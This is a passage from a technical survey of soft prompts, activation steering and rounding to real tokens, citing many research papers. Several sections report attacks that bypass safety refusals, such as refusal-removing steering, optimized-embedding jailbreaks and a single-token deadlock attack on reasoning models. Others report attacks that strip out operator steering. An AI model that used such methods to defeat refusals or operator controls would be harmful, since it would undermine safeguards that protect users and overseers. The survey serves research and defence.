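A vector v for refusal or for a persona usually has a small dot product v · d with the difference d between two tokens' representations, so the original token stays nearest to the steered state. The search can therefore return the original prompt even when the steered state is far from every natural one.

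To test longer texts, the team put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests in front of each prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, prompts with 32 or 64 examples reduced refusals, as steering does. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. Adding examples did not reduce the distance in the other two models either. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal through different internal mechanisms.

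Distance is a rough measure of this, however, because a long prefix changes many things unrelated to refusal. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt and treated the difference in activations as the instruction's effect. The effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained a steering method to vary its strength from token to token, and tested it in Llama-3.2-3B with instructions that make the model flatter the user. From layer 10 onward, the method matched an instruction's activations more closely than other flattery instructions did. Two texts that ask for the same behavior can therefore differ more in their activations than a text and a well-fitted steering method do.

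Mishra and colleagues also tried soft prefixes of 1 to 15 tokens, which failed to reproduce the steered replies. Their theorems do not cover soft prompts, because the set of free vectors is uncountable. The failure may therefore reflect only the limits of the optimization.

### What an unreachable state implies about behavior

In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations at those positions still differed from the steered ones. The output was reachable by text even though no match for the internal state had turned up. (Copying gives the user nothing new, since the reply was already in the prompt.)

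Exact equality is a strict standard. If a model is injective, even "Please answer in German" and "Answer in German, please" never give the same state, though both are likely to get a German reply. The theorems also apply when λ is one millionth, so they rule out reproducing a steered state with text even if the steering has no visible effect on the output. The same text can also give slightly different activations when the computer processes it together with other inputs, so Mishra and colleagues accepted approximate matches for natural prompts.

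A model's output often changes little when its activations move slightly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved in small steps from one to the other. For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed near either end and jumped somewhere in between. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Some of this stability comes from later layers undoing a change. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers injected a steering vector, and the residual stream moved back toward its normal course over the following layers.

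So a text may only need to reach the right region of activation space. It is harder to say whether steered states lie in regions that text can reach, because effective steering has to push the model out of its usual behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the hypothesis that steering sometimes degrades output because later layers receive states unlike any in training. Consistent with this, Mishra and colleagues found that the persona vector turned the output of two of their models into garbage at λ = 2, so they used λ = 1 for those. They leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones to future work.

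For simple behaviors, text and steering can be interchangeable. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. They varied the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt, up to 128. They modeled the log-odds of answering in line with a given persona as the sum of a starting value, a term proportional to the steering strength, and a term that grows with the number of examples. If the log-odds start at −2, a probability of 12%, adding 2 through either steering or examples raises the probability to 50%. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities.

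Mishra and colleagues reply that steering a model and giving it examples still produce different internal states. Both findings can be true, because Bigelow and colleagues match a single probability, while Mishra and colleagues require thousands of numbers to match at every position.

The results that Mishra and colleagues report on 572 harmful requests show that the step from states to behavior can fail. They compared steering with a simple text-level intervention that leaves activations alone. The numbers are the share of replies without a refusal phrase:

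| Model | No intervention | Text-level intervention | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B, adversarially trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, text did almost as well as steering (0.960 against 0.980), even though, by the theorems, no text reproduces the steered states. One of the paper's captions states that no real prompt exhibits steered behavior, which is too strong if "behavior" means answering instead of refusing.

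The adversarially trained model, which had learned to withstand disturbances of its activations, shows the opposite pattern. Steering still worked on 91% of the requests, while the text-level intervention worked on none. This supports the paper's more careful conclusion that successful steering does not by itself show that a text attack exists. But this is one intervention on one model. The zero could mean that no text works or only that a working text hasn't been found, and the theorems can't settle which. The scores also rest on counting refusal phrases, the measure that Schwinn and colleagues warn against.

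### How closely a suffix can imitate a steering vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tests approximate matching directly. The main experiment used a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. Akar added the vector at four layers, at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, and recorded the resulting activations as a target. Akar then searched for a 20-token suffix of real tokens that would minimise the sum of squared differences between the unsteered model's activations at those positions and the target.

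The suffixes reproduced the behavior well. In Gemma-2-2B, they produced German replies to 86.7% of 30 questions, compared with 90% for the steering vector added at the same template positions. The suffixes reached 96.7% in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% in Llama-3.2-3B.

These results used a steering strength of 2. At strength 1, free vectors had a clear advantage:

| Model | Strength | Real-token suffix | Soft suffix |
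|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

The soft suffixes also got closer to the target activations than any real-token suffix. Rounding them to real tokens left no German replies. In Qwen3-1.7B at strength 2, the soft suffix did worse than real tokens because the model often returned nothing. Akar suspects this happened because the vector pushed the model's activations to extreme values.

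The advantage of soft suffixes at strength 1 shows how much harder it is to match a particular set of activations with real tokens, at least with this search. It isn't evidence of an existence gap for the behavior, since a plain request for a German answer would presumably work. For a suffix trained on 20 questions at once, the distance to the target fell quickly, changed little after about 100 steps, and never reached zero. The theorems predict that it can't reach zero, but a limited search could also stop improving well before it finds the best available text.

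Matching the target more closely did not always produce more German. Halfway through one search on Gemma-2-2B, Akar had another language model rewrite the suffix as fluent text, then continued the search from the rewritten version. The resulting suffix succeeded on 96.7% of new questions, compared with 73.3% for a suffix found without the rewrite, but its final distance to the target was not noticeably smaller.

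The number of positions the text has to match also matters. A suffix can't affect the activations of the user's message, because a token in this kind of transformer can't affect the positions before it. Akar therefore tried a prefix, which can affect them. At strength 2 in Gemma-2-2B, a prefix optimized to match only the template positions produced German replies to 60% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for one that also had to match the user's message. Most steering experiments, including those of Mishra and colleagues, change the activations of both the template and the user's message.

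For refusal, Akar found a weaker equivalence between suffixes and steering vectors than for German.

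## How much text one free vector can force

A soft token can hold thousands of times as many bits as a hard token, but the extra bits are useful only if the network produces different texts from slightly different vectors. Several groups have measured how much text a single soft token can make a model produce by training the token to make the model reproduce a known passage.

### The cramming experiment

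Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used prompt tuning to train a single soft token to make a frozen model output a whole text. The optimizer started from random numbers and took up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if the model's top choice was correct at every position. For larger models and longer texts, this took 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Each text needs its own vector. If the optimization succeeds, the model should reproduce the whole text from that vector alone.

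The number format sets a ceiling. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(db) values, so it can select among at most that many texts. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this limits the length of an arbitrary sequence to

N ≤ d·b / log₂ V

In Llama-3.2-1B, a vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers, enough for 3,862 tokens. Predictable texts can be longer, as with the counting bound for hard prompts.

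Kuratov and colleagues tried 50 texts at each of several lengths and counted a length as recovered if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. Some texts came from old books, and others were made of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The information gain in the table is the number of bits by which the vector lowers the model's total cross-entropy on the text.

| Model | Book text, tokens | Book text, bits gained | Random words, tokens | Random words, bits gained |
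|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

Having seen the text in training doesn't explain the result. The models had probably seen the books, but Llama-3.1-8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data. Model size alone doesn't determine the length either. Pythia-2.8B reached only 128 tokens of book text, a quarter as many as the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

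The amount of text that vectors can force grows almost in proportion to their number. Sixteen vectors were enough to force 7,168 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, or 448 tokens per vector. Storing the vectors instead of the text doesn't save disk space, because the vector for a 1,568-token text takes up slightly more room than the text itself.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, report that Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed all 60 of their English and Spanish passages, some over 200 tokens long, from one vector each. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single free vector forced random strings of 150 characters. By the counting bound, a typical string of that kind needs dozens of real tokens. So real models have an existence gap when prompts must be very short, because a free vector can force exact strings that no equally short prompt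 of real tokens can.

### Why bits are a better measure than tokens

The cross-entropy of a text is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 adds about 10. The model can predict much of an ordinary book without the vector, so the vector has to supply far less information for a book than for random words.

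This explains the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which recovered twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, though the information gain differed by only 7%. Kuratov and colleagues also found a cutoff for each model. The vector could fully recover a text whose cross-entropy was below the cutoff, and it removed a roughly constant number of bits from any text above it. With a cutoff of 4,900 bits, for example, the best vector found would reduce a text's cross-entropy from 6,000 bits to about 1,100. The gain was less uniform in the Pythia models, where it was clearly higher on random words than on books.

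Choosing one real token supplies about 17 bits in the Llama 3 models. This is also the limit on average information gain when the texts are sampled from the model itself. Let P(x) be the probability of text x without a prompt and Q_v(x) its probability after token v. For any token v, the average of Q_v(x)/P(x) over texts sampled from P is at most 1, because the probabilities Q_v(x) sum to at most 1. The ratio for the best token is no larger than the sum of the ratios for all V tokens in the vocabulary, so its average is at most V. The information gain is the base-2 logarithm of the best token's ratio, so its average is at most log₂ V.

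By the same argument, a hard prompt needs at least 287 tokens to supply 4,866 bits on average. This is only a guide for books, which are not samples from the model, and a short title may supply hundreds of bits about a poem that the model has memorized. Still, one soft token in this experiment supplied as many bits as nearly 300 ideally chosen hard tokens could, using about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector can store.

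### What 99% accuracy hides

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, where the model gets the correct preceding tokens at every position, even if it would have written something else. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that this usually happens. They repeated the experiment with 1,568-token texts in Llama-3.1-8B and reached 99.1% accuracy with teacher forcing. But when the model generated freely, only 0.4% of its tokens matched the text. In all 50 texts, the first two tokens were both wrong. At these positions, the model has almost nothing but the vector to predict from, whereas at later positions teacher forcing also gives it the correct preceding text. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss fixed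 the first one in most texts, but the second was still wrong in 96% of them.

Their remedy, progressive cramming, extends the target one token at a time. The optimizer finds a vector that produces the first token, then starts from that vector to find one that produces the first two, and so on. It stops when it can't get every token right within its budget, which is 1,000 steps for each new token and 10,000 in total. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens across the 50 books (standard deviation 380) with no errors under teacher forcing, and an information gain of 4,391 bits.

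These lengths depend on the search method, and a vector can force longer text. Tarasov and colleagues also wrote the vector as Wz + b, where z has 256 numbers, and optimized W, z and b together. Direct optimization could reach any vector this form can, but using the form raised the average length to 1,697 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and from 335 to 957 in SmolLM2-1.7B.

They also found limits to information gain as a measure. They divided the model's output scores by a temperature before computing the loss, which changes how confident the model has to be. At a temperature of 0.1, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B forced 1,557 tokens and gained 2,141 bits. At 0.75, the number of tokens fell slightly to 1,509, but the gain rose to 4,834 bits. Information gain depends on how much probability the correct tokens receive, while greedy decoding only requires each one to be the most probable. Information gain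 therefore measures the vector's effect on the model's probabilities, which is not quite the same as the information needed to pick out the text.

### Why the reported accuracies differ

*Progressive Cramming* reports two accuracies for free generation after ordinary cramming of 1,568 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% in one table and 40.4% in another. They differ because the vectors in the second table were more accurate with teacher forcing. The runs behind the 0.4% figure reached 99.1%, which leaves about 15 wrong tokens in each text, including the first two. The runs behind the 40.4% figure reached 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per text on average, so many texts probably had no mistakes.

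The spread of the results supports this. Their standard deviation is 48.6 percentage points, close to the maximum of 49.1 for a mean of 40.4%, so nearly every text must have come out either almost entirely correct or almost entirely wrong. The mean therefore indicates that about four texts in ten succeeded, not that a typical text was 40% correct.

For progressive cramming, the paper's main comparison reports 100% accuracy in free generation, but an appendix reports 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. In exact arithmetic, 100% would be right. If the model's top choice is correct after every correct prefix, each token it generates forms a correct prefix for the next, so the whole text is correct.

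On a GPU, teacher forcing and generation calculate token scores slightly differently. Teacher forcing processes the whole text at once, while generation processes sequences of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. The attention software adds numbers in an order that depends on the sequence length, which changes the last digits of the sums. Progressive cramming accepts a token as soon as its score is the highest by any margin, so these tiny changes can give another token the highest score. Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost text by running generation on sequences of the same length as in training. Using higher numerical precision alone didn't help.

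Another solution is to require the correct token's score to be at least 1 above the runner-up's, and to give extra weight to tokens that fall short. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made free generation perfect but reduced the average length to 700 tokens. With the Wz + b method, the average was 843. The 1,438-token figure therefore applies when generation reproduces the training calculation exactly, and 700 to 850 tokens is a safer figure for ordinary software.

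### Hundreds of tokens in a single pass

In the experiments so far, the model writes one token at a time and can use what it has already written. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, instead generated all N tokens in a single run of the network. Their input was a trained vector e followed by N − 1 copies of another trained vector m. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of book text or 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99% accuracy. Since the model never reads its own output here, an early mistake can't affect later tokens.

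For natural text, this is often about half of what the same number of vectors can force with token-by-token generation. For random words, the two capacities are much closer, presumably because earlier words don't help much in predicting later ones.

One vector m repeated N times fails even for two tokens, with an average accuracy of 45%. If every position holds the same vector, attention averages identical values, so the attention weights don't affect the result. In models such as Llama, position affects only those weights. Every position therefore has the same state after the first layer, and likewise after every later layer, so the network predicts the same token everywhere. Adding a different vector e at the start lets the predictions differ, because the balance of attention between e and the copies of m can change from one position to the next.

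Mezentsev and Oseledets found that up to 256 texts could share either e or m and still be reproduced almost perfectly, if the optimizer was run from several random starting points. So a single vector can carry nearly everything specific to a text, while the other mainly makes the positions different.

### What a crammed vector does inside the model

Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model can still do other tasks with a crammed vector before its input. They used HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, two multiple-choice benchmarks on which guessing gives 25%. For each question, they trained a vector to reproduce the prompt, then put it in front of the same prompt. Adding the vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, even though the original text was still in the input.

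The vector also receives between 20% and 60% of the total attention in some middle layers. That alone is not unusual, since the start marker of an ordinary text receives about 70% on average in Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether this attention causes the damage, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking only the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Blocking from the last layer backward had little effect on HellaSwag until it reached the early layers, even though it covered the late layers that attended most to the vector. The pattern was the same in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

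So the early layers extract the text from the vector, and the interference also occurs there. The heavy attention in later layers is a side effect.

The number of layers also affects how much text a vector can force. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them to repair the damage, and repeated progressive cramming. The table gives the average number of tokens one vector could force.

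| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

Capacity usually rises with depth. The paper says this holds in every family, but SmolLM2-1.7B holds more with 8 layers than with all 24, possibly because the 8-layer version was retrained and the full model wasn't. Capacity also rose with width in three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers each, from 42 tokens with vectors of 576 numbers to 85 with 960 and 429 with 2,048. But the claim that larger models always hold more at the same depth fails across families, since four layers of SmolLM2-1.7B hold more than four layers of Qwen3-8B.

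### Rich content or brittle steering

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming works by brittle steering, and that a crammed vector does not encode the text in a form the model can flexibly use. But in one sense the vector must contain the text, because a frozen model has no other source for a random sequence of words. Cramming also tends to take more optimization steps when the text carries more information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of steps for each new token had a rank correlation of 0.59 with how improbable that token was under the model.

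Whether the vector represents what the text means is a separate question, and most of the evidence suggests that it does so weakly at best. Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones, keeping only the trained input and output tables. A vector could still force 148 tokens, compared with 335 in the trained model, even though random layers understand nothing. (The information gain was 4,396 bits, or 30 per token, which is more than it takes to name a token outright. The damaged model predicts text so badly that there is much more cross-entropy to remove.)

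Many unrelated vectors can force the same text. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors trained for one text from different random starts were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and that points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text gave errors. As the text gets longer, the region around a working vector where other vectors also work gets smaller. Tarasov and colleagues found that this region shrank about a hundredfold during progressive cramming, measured in a two-dimensional slice through the vector space.

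In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) tested whether the vectors in the two-vector method encode meaning by training them for sentences and their paraphrases in Llama-3.2-1B. The repeated vector m tended to be similar for paraphrases, while the first vector e showed this only weakly. Forcing e toward a standard sentence embedding, a vector that another model computes to represent meaning, made reconstruction much worse. Accuracy didn't drop when training required only that the similarities between different texts' e vectors follow the similarities between their sentence embeddings. So a vector can reflect some relations of meaning and still force an exact text, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

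Using the stored text for another purpose is harder. Sastre and Rosá could not get a model to do anything with their vectors except reproduce the text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Tarasov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.2% to zero when one vector encoded both the worked examples and the question. The model gave no readable answers, whereas a random vector lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the vector was trained to make the model write out the question, not answer it, so this result is weaker evidence against usable content than it looks. Accuracy was 48.1% when the vector encoded only the worked examples and the question followed as normal text.

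In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) also optimize input vectors to reconstruct a passage, but they first train the model's weights and the vectors' starting values so that the optimized vectors are useful for answering questions. After at most five gradient steps on a new passage, with the weights fixed, the model can answer questions about it from the vectors alone. The method works on short stories from the bAbI benchmark and on short passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Input vectors can therefore hold content for a model to use flexibly, but only after the model has been trained to do so, which an ordinary frozen model has not.

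## What is lost when a soft prompt is rounded to real tokens

The first systematic test of rounding, by Khashabi and colleagues, showed that it does not reliably translate a soft prompt into text with the same effect. A reliable translation would let a user with text-only access do whatever the soft prompt does, and would let a reader see what the soft prompt makes the model do.

### Good soft prompts that round to almost any text

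Khashabi and colleagues tried to find soft prompts that solve one task but round to a text about something else. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They also picked 62 texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large text collection, including a line of C++ code.

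For each target text p of n tokens, they trained a soft prompt P of the same length to minimize

L(P) + γ · ‖P − E(p)‖² / n

Here L is the loss on the task and E(p) holds the table vectors of the target text. The number γ, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the soft prompt toward those vectors. For comparison, other soft prompts were trained without the pull. Both kinds started from E(p).

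| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the target text after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On four of the five tasks, the rounded text matched the target almost word for word, and accuracy was at most about 2% lower than with the unconstrained prompt. An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. On the fifth task, from the TREC dataset, the text matched less closely and accuracy fell further. One soft prompt rounded exactly to the line of C++ and still rated film reviews with 50.5% accuracy on the five-class task, about as well as an ordinary soft prompt.

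The experiment measured these accuracies with the soft prompts and didn't test the rounded texts. But if rounding preserved the effect, all 62 unrelated texts would have to make GPT-2 equally good at classifying film reviews, which is hard to believe.

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts that rounded to them. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, the same as for the irrelevant texts. So even when a soft prompt rounds to a sensible description of its task, the description is no evidence of how the prompt works. They warn that a company could sell a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly and show customers an innocent rounded text as its explanation.

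### A region for every token

These results are possible because a whole region of vector space rounds to each token, and the network can respond differently to different points in that region. If the nearest other token is at distance D, the region includes every point within D/2 of its token, since by the triangle inequality any such point is closer to that token than to any other.

This proof covers any rule based on a true distance. In their experiments, Khashabi and colleagues used the highest dot product, which isn't a true distance. Under that rule, a token may have no region. If its vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its dot product with any x is the same weighted average of their dot products with x, so at least one of theirs is always as high or higher. The high overlaps in the table show that this was rarely an obstacle in GPT-2.

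The regions also extend much further than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. A vector leaves its region only after moving more than halfway toward some other token, measured along the line between the two. If vectors have 4,096 numbers, only about 1/64 (1/√4,096) of a random movement's length points toward any particular token. The vector would therefore have to move about 32 times the distance between the two tokens to pass the halfway point. Among 128,256 tokens, at least one will be four or five times better aligned than usual, but the movement still has to be several times as long as the distance between tokens. Although training does not move vectors at random, an ordinary task loss doesn't pull them toward other tokens.

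A soft token can therefore change a great deal while its nearest word stays the same. *EmbedGrad* (2025) tunes the vectors of a prompt, looks up their nearest tokens, and describes the changes as fine adjustments, such as a blend of "analyze" and "evaluate", that make the prompt more effective without altering its core meaning. That may be true of small changes made for a task the prompt already describes. But the nearest tokens can't show this, because Khashabi and colleagues found vectors that had the same nearest tokens but did something unrelated.

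Khashabi and colleagues could more easily make a soft prompt do its task while rounding to unrelated text when the model was larger or the prompt was longer. On two-class film reviews, forcing the prompt to round to an unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and by 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. They suggest that depth is responsible, because more layers can turn a small difference at the input into a large one at the output. But the larger GPT-2 models also have longer input vectors, which give each soft token more numbers to adjust. This could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of depth.

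Prompt length had a clearer effect. When four-vector prompts stayed accurate, their rounded text shared less than 60% of its words with the target. With 14 or more vectors, the overlap was nearly complete and accuracy hardly fell. Each vector can presumably stay closer to its token when more vectors contribute to the prompt's effect.

### Soft prompts that round to where they started

If regions are this large, rounding should often return the tokens that training started from. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, while trying to hide system prompts, the instructions a company places before a user's message. They took instructions such as "Reply with a pirate accent" and trained a soft prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same replies. Each soft prompt began as ten random tokens.

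The soft prompts worked. On a set of trivia-like questions, replies generated with them scored 40.3 for overlap with replies from the original instruction, compared with 18.1 for replies generated with no instruction. Two batches of replies from the original instruction scored only 37.1 against each other, because the model samples its words at random.

Pape and colleagues then rounded the soft prompts to real tokens, using both straight-line distance and the angle between vectors. The large majority of the resulting tokens were the random ones that training had started from. A word from the original instruction, such as "summary", occasionally appeared among nonsense. On one measure of similarity in meaning to the original instructions, the rounded texts scored 0.26 and 0.24, while random tokens scored 0.27. These scores don't measure the texts' effects on the model, but a string of mostly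 random tokens is unlikely to produce an effect such as a pirate accent.

When training starts from a meaningful text, rounding can also remove everything the training added. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) optimized the vectors of harmful requests so that chat models would answer them. Across four models, two AI judges agreed that 72% to 79% of the replies were harmful on one set of requests, and 38% to 50% on another. Rounding the optimized vectors to the nearest tokens gave back the original request word for word every time, and these models learn to refuse such plain requests.

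Li and colleagues present the unchanged wording as built into their method rather than as something they measured. The method makes unchanged wording likely but doesn't guarantee it. A penalty pulls each vector back toward its token, but its weight is only 0.0001. Training takes 100 steps, each of which changes a number in the vector by about 0.0003, so a number can move by roughly 0.03 in total. That isn't negligible, since the numbers in one Llama model's embedding table have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The vectors probably keep their words because the region that rounds to each token is large.

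### A solution that tolerates noise but not rounding

A more detailed test used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single soft token that kept such a model from finishing. The token made words like "Wait" and "But" more probable at the end of each step, so the model kept writing doubts about its own reasoning. On 50 school mathematics problems, R1-Llama, a model with 8 billion weights, reached the 4,000-token limit every time with this token in front of the problem, and on 2% of the problems without it.

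After rounding, the loss typically returned to its level before training. Zhang and colleagues explain that rounding fails when the distance from the trained vector to the nearest token (the rounding error) is larger than the distance the vector can move before it stops working (the tolerance).

To test how far a vector could move without losing its effect, they trained two successful vectors from different random starts and measured the loss at points along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could move a little. When they rounded every point on the line to real tokens, the loss was high everywhere, including at the two trained vectors.

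They also tried to widen the tolerance by adding random noise to the vector at every training step. Training still succeeded when the noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the numbers in the embedding table, but rounding failed as before.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, noise of this size has a length of about 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, while a typical token vector has a length of about 1.3. The trained vector could therefore withstand random movements about ten times as long as a token vector. A random movement is spread over all 4,096 directions, so it moves the vector only about 0.2 along any one of them. Replacing the trained vector with a token moves it entirely in one direction, and if the network is sensitive to that direction, a much shorter movement can destroy the effect. Training with noise may also make the vector longer, since noise matters less to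 a long vector, and that would take it further from every token.

Other ways of measuring distance didn't help, and neither did rounding during training. Zhang and colleagues rounded the vector every 300 steps and continued training from the result. The loss jumped at each rounding and then came back down, but the jumps did not get smaller.

Finally, they put the trained vector into the embedding table in place of an existing token's vector. On every problem, typing that token then trapped all four models they tested. This changes the model, so it doesn't count as finding a prompt. But it shows that the vector works just as well when it enters the model through the table, and that the earlier failures came from the change in its position.

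### Soft tokens outside the range of real ones

A trained vector can be far from every token vector and still lie among them, inside the convex hull of the embedding table. The hull is the set of all mixtures of token vectors whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the notation of *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), it is the set of all Wq, where W is the embedding table and q is a list of such weights. In the toy model with four tokens, the hull is the diamond that has the tokens as its corners.

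The convex-hull test restricts soft tokens to weighted averages of real token embeddings and checks whether they still work. This shows whether an effect depends on leaving the hull, but a soft token that passes can still fail when rounded to a real token. In the toy model with a tolerance of 0.25, the soft token (0.6, 0.4) lies in the diamond-shaped hull and produces the target output, but it rounds to (1, 0), which does not. A vector can also be outside the hull while very close to a token at one of its corners, because most directions from a corner lead out of the hull.

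Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, applied the test to Mancelle-3B, a model they trained with a separate channel for controlling what it writes. An operator uses the channel to make the model bring up some concept, and a judge scores from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appears. The attacker adds four soft tokens after the user's instruction to make the concept disappear. Over 20 concepts, the results depended heavily on which vectors the attacker could choose:

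| What the attacker could set | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 vectors of each soft token | 1.44 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Only the 14 value embeddings | 1.52 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Only the input vector | 1.41 | 1.08 | 77% |
| Mixtures of real tokens | 1.50 | 1.35 | 90% |
| Mixtures, rounded to real tokens | 1.48 | 1.46 | 99% |

The attack removed most of the steering when all the vectors were free, little when the soft tokens had to be mixtures of real ones, and essentially nothing after rounding. (Rounding here means taking the token with the largest weight in the mixture, which isn't always the nearest one.)

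A token in an ordinary language model supplies one vector, at the input, but a token in Mancelle-3B supplies 15. The additional 14 are value embeddings, which the model adds to the token's attention values in every other layer. An attacker who can set these freely writes directly into 14 layers, which is closer to activation steering than to a soft prompt.

The two kinds of vector also differ in whether their size matters. Mancelle-3B rescales the input vector to a standard size right after looking it up, so only its direction matters. It adds the value embeddings without rescaling them, so they can have any size. Castillo and colleagues found that in the successful attacks, 36% to 43% of the numbers in the value embeddings they examined fell outside the range of all real tokens, compared with 0.8% of the numbers in the input vectors.

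When the attacker could set only the input vector, Castillo and colleagues calculated the value embeddings from it, as an average of real tokens' value embeddings weighted toward the most similar tokens. Such an average always lies in the hull of the real value embeddings, so the attacker could not move the value embeddings out of range, which was how the attack worked. This explains why freeing the input vector alone achieved so little.

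Soft tokens restricted to mixtures of real ones sometimes work about as well as free soft tokens. Castillo and colleagues ran similar attacks on three ordinary open models, which have no value embeddings. When an instruction in the prompt steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, free soft tokens left 45% of the concept score and mixtures left 51%. In a version of Pythia-2.8B trained to follow steering instructions, both left 33%. The difference was larger in SmolLM3-3B, where free soft tokens left 34% and mixtures left 50%. When the models were steered by adding a difference-of-means vector to the activations, mixtures reduced the score much less than free soft tokens did in two of the models. Mixtures left 93% of the score in Qwen and 90% in SmolLM3-3B, while free soft tokens left 67% and 54%.

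The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because they were optimized for 256 steps and the free vectors for only 64, when their attack was still improving. Even so, when an instruction steers the model, mixtures of real tokens can do much of what free vectors do in ordinary models. Castillo and colleagues tested rounding these mixtures only on Mancelle-3B, where the mixtures had little effect even before rounding.

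### Distance, sharpness and accumulation

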